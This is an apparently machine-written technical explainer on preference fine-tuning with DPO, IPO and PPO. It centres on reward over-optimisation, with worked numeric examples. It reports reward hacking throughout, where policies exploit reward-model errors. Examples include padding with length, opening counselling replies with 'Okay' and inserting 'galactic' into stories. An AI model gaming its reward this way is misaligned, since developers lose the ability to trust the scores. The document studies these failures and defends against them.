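# DPO, IPO and PPO for preference fine-tuning: which objective over-optimises the reward, and why

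## Preference pairs, reward models and the reference policy

In the preference fine-tuning stage of training, developers take a language model that already writes fluent text, collect judgments about which of two responses is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses reinforcement learning to maximise the score that a separately trained network gives the model's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the judgments themselves, without the separate network. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is similar to DPO but uses a different loss function.

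Training with any of these methods can reach a point where the number the method optimises keeps improving, but the responses stop getting better or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they disagree about which method is most prone to it and why. They attribute it to different parts of the set-up that the methods share: the data, the scores, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the source of the responses.

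### What a comparison records

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people have written to sample prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model at OpenAI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then becomes the reference policy, which is used in later steps to measure how far the policy being trained has moved.

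Writing good responses is slow work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, point out that people's relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. So the next step asks only for comparisons. One record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career |
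| Preferred response | Ask for one project outside your usual work; find a mentor; take a short course; write down the tasks you still enjoy; book a proper holiday. |
| Rejected response | Enthusiasm matters for a successful career. Try to stay positive and remember why you started. |

Ouyang and colleagues wrote the prompt to resemble customers' requests; the responses are invented for illustration. The record doesn't include a score, a reason for the choice, or any sign of how close the choice was. Closeness matters because InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed many of the recorded preferences.

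In the textbook setup, the reference policy writes both responses in each pair, but in practice the responses may come from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. A smaller model trained on this dataset learns from comparisons between texts it might never have written. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues create a substitute reference policy by first training on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

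### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into something a policy can maximise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

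The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%, but no finite lead gives 100%.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores. Developers typically start from the supervised model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise the average over all records of

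−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The reward model is trained by ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the loss for that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, so the reward has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

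Reward models overfit easily. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in many correlated pairs. Putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented this.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also restricts which preferences a model can express. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of one point in each case. A must then score two points above C, which means people prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, people still rank the responses A, B, C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves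 that scores exist exactly when the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every triangle of responses. When they don't, a bigger network does not help. The restriction applies to DPO as well as the usual reward model, because DPO makes the same assumption about scores. Avoiding it was one of the motives for IPO.

### The common objective and its solution

Given scores, the obvious plan is to train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Unrestrained, the policy would move to whatever the reward model happens to rate highest, including text unlike anything in the comparisons. So the objective charges for movement:

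maximise (average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for each response divided by the reference policy's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

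PPO optimises this objective by trial and error, while DPO uses the objective's exact solution to derive a loss on the comparisons. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, keeps the same form of objective but writes τ for β. It replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the probability that people prefer a response to another drawn from the source of the data.

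The exact solution is short:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, π⋆ is the best policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. One step of algebra shows that, for any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π⋆. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ maximises the objective. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, but it is easy to compute when there are only three responses.

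Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36, 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 and 0.2 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.07. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.73, gives the new policy's probabilities.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
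| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At β = 1 the policy favours A but still sometimes chooses B. Always choosing A would raise the average reward to 1 but incur a KL penalty of 0.69, for a net value of 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the policy in the table. At β = 0.1 the same calculation favours choosing A almost every time. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by e when β is 1 and by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when β is 0.1, so a small error in the scores can badly distort the policy at low β.

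The formula only reweights the reference policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and a rare response needs a large reward to become common.

People often describe a run by its KL budget, the amount of divergence allowed or used, rather than by β. This is because the same β leads to different amounts of movement under different losses, while divergence is the same quantity for all of them. The right budget depends on how good the scores are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues from an idealised model that the worthwhile budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies a small fixed increase.

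### Fixed responses and fresh ones

In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of responses collected and labelled beforehand. In online training, the current policy writes new responses during training, and a person, a reward model or another language model acting as judge labels them. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call an online method on-policy if the policy that writes the responses is the one being trained, and off-policy otherwise.

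PPO is online, meaning that it trains on responses sampled from the current policy. Standard DPO and IPO are offline, and their losses never require a sample from the policy. PPO's new responses are usually scored by a reward model trained on earlier human comparisons, rather than by people, so the scores are extrapolations when the responses are unlike those in the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and retraining the reward model, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its supervised models. DPO's loss can also be used with new data, as in iterative DPO, which applies it in rounds, each on new responses from the latest model. An experiment that compares PPO with ordinary DPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the responses.

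### Three things that writers call over-optimisation

Over-optimisation originally meant that **a proxy score rises while quality falls**, which is commonly called "reward hacking". The reward model stands in for human judgment, and the policy learns to produce responses on which the two differ. Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation strictly, as the regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Other writers also include the stage at which quality stops improving.

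In the three-response example, one mistake in the reward model is enough to cause over-optimisation. Suppose that people really value B at 1 and A at 0, so the reward model has swapped the top two. The proxy reward is 0.30 under the reference policy, 0.74 at β = 1 and 1.00 at β = 0.1, while true quality is 0.10, 0.13 and almost exactly zero, respectively. Mild optimisation helps because it mostly removes C, which really is bad, but strong optimisation also removes B, the response people value most.

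To observe this, experimenters need to measure both the proxy score and some better indicator of quality at several values of the KL divergence. Human judgment at every point would be expensive, so they commonly treat a large reward model's score as the true reward and call it the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. This set-up lets experimenters measure the "true" reward directly, but that reward includes the large model's flaws.

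**The policy overfits the recorded preferences.** The preference recorded in a dataset can be stronger than the one people actually have. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair on which 80% of people would choose the same response, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39 under Bradley-Terry. Three labellers will all choose that response about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51), and if a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. No finite reward difference can match a recorded preference of 100%, so the training loss on that pair keeps falling as the difference grows.

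The usual check for overfitting is to hold some comparisons back from training and watch for the loss on them to rise while the training loss falls. Barla and colleagues warn against using this validation loss to decide when to stop DPO, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of what the model generates. The InstructGPT team similarly found that, during supervised fine-tuning, validation loss got worse after one pass through the data while human ratings continued to improve for several more.

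**DPO can move probability to responses that nobody compared.** Suppose labellers preferred response A to response B and never judged response C. Their comparison gives no information about C, and DPO's loss on the pair depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed since the reference policy. If training moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.7 to 4, so the loss improves. However, the policy now produces A less than half as often as before and produces C 75% of the time. Wills and colleagues make the general point that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. When the preferred response loses probability, researchers call this likelihood displacement.

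This problem takes little effort to detect. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), advises developers to monitor the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses during training, together with the KL divergence and held-out preference accuracy. If both likelihoods fall, other responses must have gained probability, since the total is always one. Finding out which responses gained it, and whether they are worse, requires sampling from the policy and having someone judge the results.

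Only the last two meanings apply to DPO and IPO without adjustment. The first requires a score that stays fixed while the policy changes, and DPO has no such score. Its implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), takes the place of the reward model in the loss, but it is a function of the policy and changes with every update. Each policy is by definition the best policy for its own implicit reward, so that reward cannot be used to detect exploitation. Its average over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a rise in the average shows only that the policy has moved further from the reference.

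Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. They plot how often GPT-4 prefers the model's summary to a human-written one as the KL divergence increases, and treat a rise followed by a fall as the counterpart of over-optimising a reward model. Barla and colleagues use the training loss as the measure that improves while the responses do not. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), applies the older vocabulary to DPO's implicit reward, which it describes as departing from human intent at higher KL budgets. That wording suggests that DPO has a fixed target, as PPO does. A falling win-rate curve for DPO shows that quality declined as the policy moved, but the decline could equally come from overfitting the labels or from drifting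 towards responses that were never compared.

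## PPO and the over-optimisation of a learned reward model

PPO is older than preference fine-tuning of chat models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where the simulator or game supplies the reward. In preference fine-tuning, a reward model supplies it instead.

### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens generated so far as a state. At the start of an update, the policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarisation, uses batches of 512 responses and a million responses in total.

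The reward model then scores each complete response once, using its output at the end-of-text token. Its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless because reward-model training used only the final output. In that reproduction, a response without an end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1.

Next comes the KL penalty, which PPO usually charges token by token:

reward for token t = −β log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

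Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The rewards for a whole response add up to r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and averaging this sum over the policy's responses gives the KL-penalised objective of the previous section. Developers choose very different values of β. The summarisation reproduction uses 0.05, as does *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which lowers it to 0.0325 for larger reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that Anthropic used 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty.

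One score for a whole response gives no indication of which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. The summarisation reproduction starts this network from a copy of the reward model. Comparing its predictions before and after each token gives an estimate of the token's advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected:

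δₜ = rewardₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Vₜ is the prediction before token t, and V is zero after the last token. The constant λ, often 0.95, sets how far the estimate relies on what actually happened later rather than on the network's next prediction. Here is an invented three-token response with a score of 2:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference policy | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
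| Reward, with β = 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 2 − 0.02 = 1.98 |
| Predicted reward before the token | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| δ | −0.11 | 0.405 | 0.18 |
| Advantage, with λ = 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The value network initially predicted 1.5, and the response received 1.975. The second token gets the most credit because the prediction jumped after it. The prediction fell slightly after the first token, but that token's credit still includes part of the later gains.

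These estimates are only as accurate as the value network. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, used PPO to reduce social bias in a small model and found that the value network's loss fell only from 0.251 to 0.213. They prefer group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant of PPO with no value network. In GRPO, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score relative to the group's average.

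The last step updates the policy's weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch before sampling a new one (four in the summarisation reproduction), and clipping is meant to make this reuse safe.

### What the clip limits

Let ρₜ be the policy's current probability for token t divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

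min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and there are four cases outside it:

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None: already raised enough |
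| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None: already lowered enough |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers its probability |

The clip removes a token's contribution to the gradient once the token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, but keeps the contribution if the probability has moved the wrong way. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of a clip averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one task. If developers take only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 when they compute the gradient, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning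 from Human Feedback* (2025) drops the clip in that case.

The probability ratio can still move outside the clip range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He et al., 2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all of its benchmark tasks, where the clip's upper edge was 1.2. A clipped token contributes no gradient to bring its own ratio back, and gradients from other tokens can still move that ratio because they change shared weights. The paper also proved that the KL divergence between the old and new policies can be unlimited even when the sampled action's ratio stays within range, because that ratio places no limit on the other actions. It measured the ratios on standard reinforcement learning tasks, so the size of the effect in language models may differ.

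PPO replaces the old policy in its probability ratio with every new batch, so the old policy is not the reference policy, as *Back to Basics* (2024) points out. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch is about six times as likely after ten batches, without leaving the clipping range. Only the KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, and neither clipping nor the penalty corrects a wrong score from the reward model.

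### The gold reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation against a learned reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

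They optimised against the proxy either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. It has a known KL divergence from the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the change in gold reward since the start, they fitted these curves:

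best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The β here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty strength also written β. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps early on, and β describes how quickly the gains turn into losses.

The curves imply that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting quality at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. These results are a rough guide. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at zero, so it can't hold near the start of training.

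The best-of-n formula has better support than the reinforcement learning formula. It was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then used to predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula was chosen after several others had been tried, though a fit to the low-KL part of a run did extrapolate to the rest. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted this second formula to DPO and IPO.

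Larger proxies did better. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, so a modest reduction has a large effect. If α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A proxy trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 of random guessing. Four passes over the same data lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are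 equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though only two sizes were compared. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

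Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but it also raised the proxy score at any given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO is sensitive to batch size and other settings in general.

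They also caution against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher gold peak. The same caution applies to any graph that puts PPO and DPO on one KL axis.

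The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so the results might not apply to real human judgments.

### Where the scores go wrong

Random noise in the proxy scores alone can't explain a falling gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, half a point of true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues did see the gold score fall in their experiment, so they conclude that there must be another cause.

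They mainly attribute over-optimisation to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The proxy was trained on pairs written by the starting policy, so it has to extrapolate as the policy moves away from that starting point, and training then reinforces whatever responses the proxy overrates. This fits the finding that larger proxies have a smaller β, if larger models extrapolate better. The summarisation reproduction offers some evidence of this outside the gold experiment, since reward models with similar accuracy on the dataset scored responses quite differently. A 1-billion-parameter model matched the human labels 63% of the time and a 2.8-billion one 67%, but the smaller model agreed with GPT-3.5's judgments only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the larger one.

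The other commonly suspected cause is a feature that correlates with quality without causing it, with length as the standard example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy can then add words without adding information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, adds that users tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models learn this preference. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

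The two causes overlap, since very long answers are also unlike the training data, but new data affects them differently. Adding comparisons that include a type of response should help if the proxy was never trained on it; if labellers reward length in its own right, the proxy will learn the same preference from the new comparisons.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty, subtracting 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the side effects. Lamparth and colleagues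 argue that this is a general risk, because removing one spurious feature from the reward leaves the policy free to exploit others correlated with it. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out.

### Whether a KL penalty is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that how well a KL penalty protects depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay, and light-tailed otherwise.

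With heavy-tailed errors, they prove, a policy can have as high an average proxy reward as you like and as small a KL divergence as you like, both at once. The policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous error. To see why the tail matters, suppose the chance of an error above t is t⁻³ in one reward model (heavy) and e⁻ᵗ in another (light), for t of at least 1. The policy raises that chance to 1 in t, which adds between 1 and 1.5 points to the average reward. The KL divergence it has to spend is:

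| | Heavy tail, t⁻³ | Light tail, e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| t = 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

Under the heavy tail, the trick requires less KL divergence as the errors become more extreme, so a KL penalty hardly discourages it. True quality doesn't improve, because 999 responses in 1,000, or 999,999 in a million, are the ones the reference policy would have given. Under the light tail, the required divergence never falls much below one unit. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy grow without bound.

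They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for random token sequences and for text written by a Llama chat model mostly looked normally distributed, and so light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would incur 13 units of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so there may still be an exploit that gains a lot of reward with little KL divergence.

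Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent, and they give an example. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the mean, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. This noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. A proxy score above 6 almost always belongs to a middling response with a large positive error, which occurs about once in a thousand samples. A response good enough to earn that score without error occurs about once in a billion. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, average quality eventually returns to where it began.

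The three-response example in the previous section has no tail, since its scores run only from −1 to 1. Swapping the top two was still enough for strong optimisation to remove the response people valued most.

A KL penalty is therefore not enough in general to prevent over-optimisation. It fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. When they are light-tailed, it offers no guarantee unless the errors are also unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is not true in practice. The penalty can still make training settle earlier, which helps if its strength is set so that training settles before quality peaks. Finding that peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

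### Ensembles, constraints and retraining

Developers can try to limit the exploitation of a reward model's mistakes by training several models and trusting a score only where they agree. They can average the ensemble's scores or take the lowest. If three models score a response at 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3, the average is 1.4 and the lowest is 0.3, so taking the lowest removes most of the incentive to exploit the two models that gave high scores. It doesn't help with a mistake that all three share, and models trained on the same comparisons will probably all score longer responses too highly. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on training reward models, describes the 2023 ensemble experiments by two groups, one led by Coste and the other by Eisenstein, as showing "partial robustness".

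In constrained optimisation, the developer replaces PPO's fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model with limits that training may not cross. *PIRA* describes work of this kind by Moskovitz and colleagues as keeping policy updates close to the preference data. It concludes that such methods limit reward hacking but often fail to use the model's full potential. This is to be expected when a developer sets a limit without knowing where quality peaks, since quality falls if the limit is too loose and some of the available improvement is lost if it is too tight.

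A third option is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If retraining divides a run of total distance d into k equal stages, the final gold reward should rise by βd log k, where β is again the fitted constant. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add up across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

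### Measurements from 2026

GRPO and its variants have become a standard part of fine-tuning, and the same pattern appears there. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps with a GRPO-style method, using Bradley-Terry reward models for two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. They used outside benchmarks as the measure of quality. The reward model's score rose throughout, while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell:

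| | Counselling benchmark: peak | Counselling: final | Writing benchmark: peak | Writing: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These exploited patterns were easy to see across many responses. Neither does much harm in a single response, and a judge looking at responses one at a time could easily miss them.

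In the table's second row, another language model inspects samples of the policy's responses every five steps and describes suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to favour. A judge model then takes half a point off the reward for each pattern it finds in a response. This raised the peak and reduced the later fall, but didn't eliminate it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model with the discovered patterns added to its training data, and the policy still exploited it. This is evidence against retraining alone as a solution, although they did not collect fresh human comparisons at every stage.

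Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that developers can't rely on accuracy on held-out comparisons to choose a reward model that is hard to exploit. They used language models as judges to pick the better of two stories, instead of reward models that output a score. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. Smaller judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories when they reasoned before answering than when they answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the judges that answered at once produced better policies.

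In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 on the gold judge's Elo scale, a rating based on pairwise wins, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge that had no training on the gold labels scored 542. With a trained judge of the same size that answered without reasoning first, the policy peaked at 961. The two trained judges also had different training methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The gold judge learned from Reddit votes, and its ratings may not match what careful readers would prefer.

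Raychev and colleagues trained these policies with an online form of DPO, not with PPO or GRPO. A learned judge and a policy that could find outputs the judge misscored were enough to cause over-optimisation, even without a value network or a clipped ratio.

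## DPO and the claim that it solves the same problem as PPO

DPO and PPO have the same KL-penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to work backwards from a policy to the reward for which it would be optimal. Developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons as if it were a reward model, instead of searching for the best policy by reinforcement learning.

### The derivation

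The best policy for a reward r is π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both responses. It therefore cancels. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one,

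r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π⋆(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π⋆(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The reward-model loss is −log σ of this difference. Replacing the unknown π⋆ with the policy in training, π, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

To compute it, a developer needs only the probabilities that two models give to two existing texts.

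The three-response example from earlier illustrates the cancellation. The reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards were 1, 0 and −1, and the best policy at β = 1 had probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. Dividing each policy probability by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each value is the original reward minus log Z, which is 0.55, so the differences in reward between responses are unchanged.

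Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to the form β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each family of such rewards contains exactly one member of this form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. A policy that can assign any probabilities can therefore represent every reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

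### What an update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The σ factor sets the size of the push. It is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that a labeller would have chosen the rejected response.

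At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 when it is two points lower. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

The weight also determines the gap in implicit reward at which training on a pair settles. If 73% of labellers prefer the same response, their labels increase the gap and the other 27% of labels reduce it. The two effects balance when the gap is one point, which is the gap the Bradley-Terry model assigns to a 73% preference. If all labellers prefer the same response, no labels reduce the gap, so it keeps growing.

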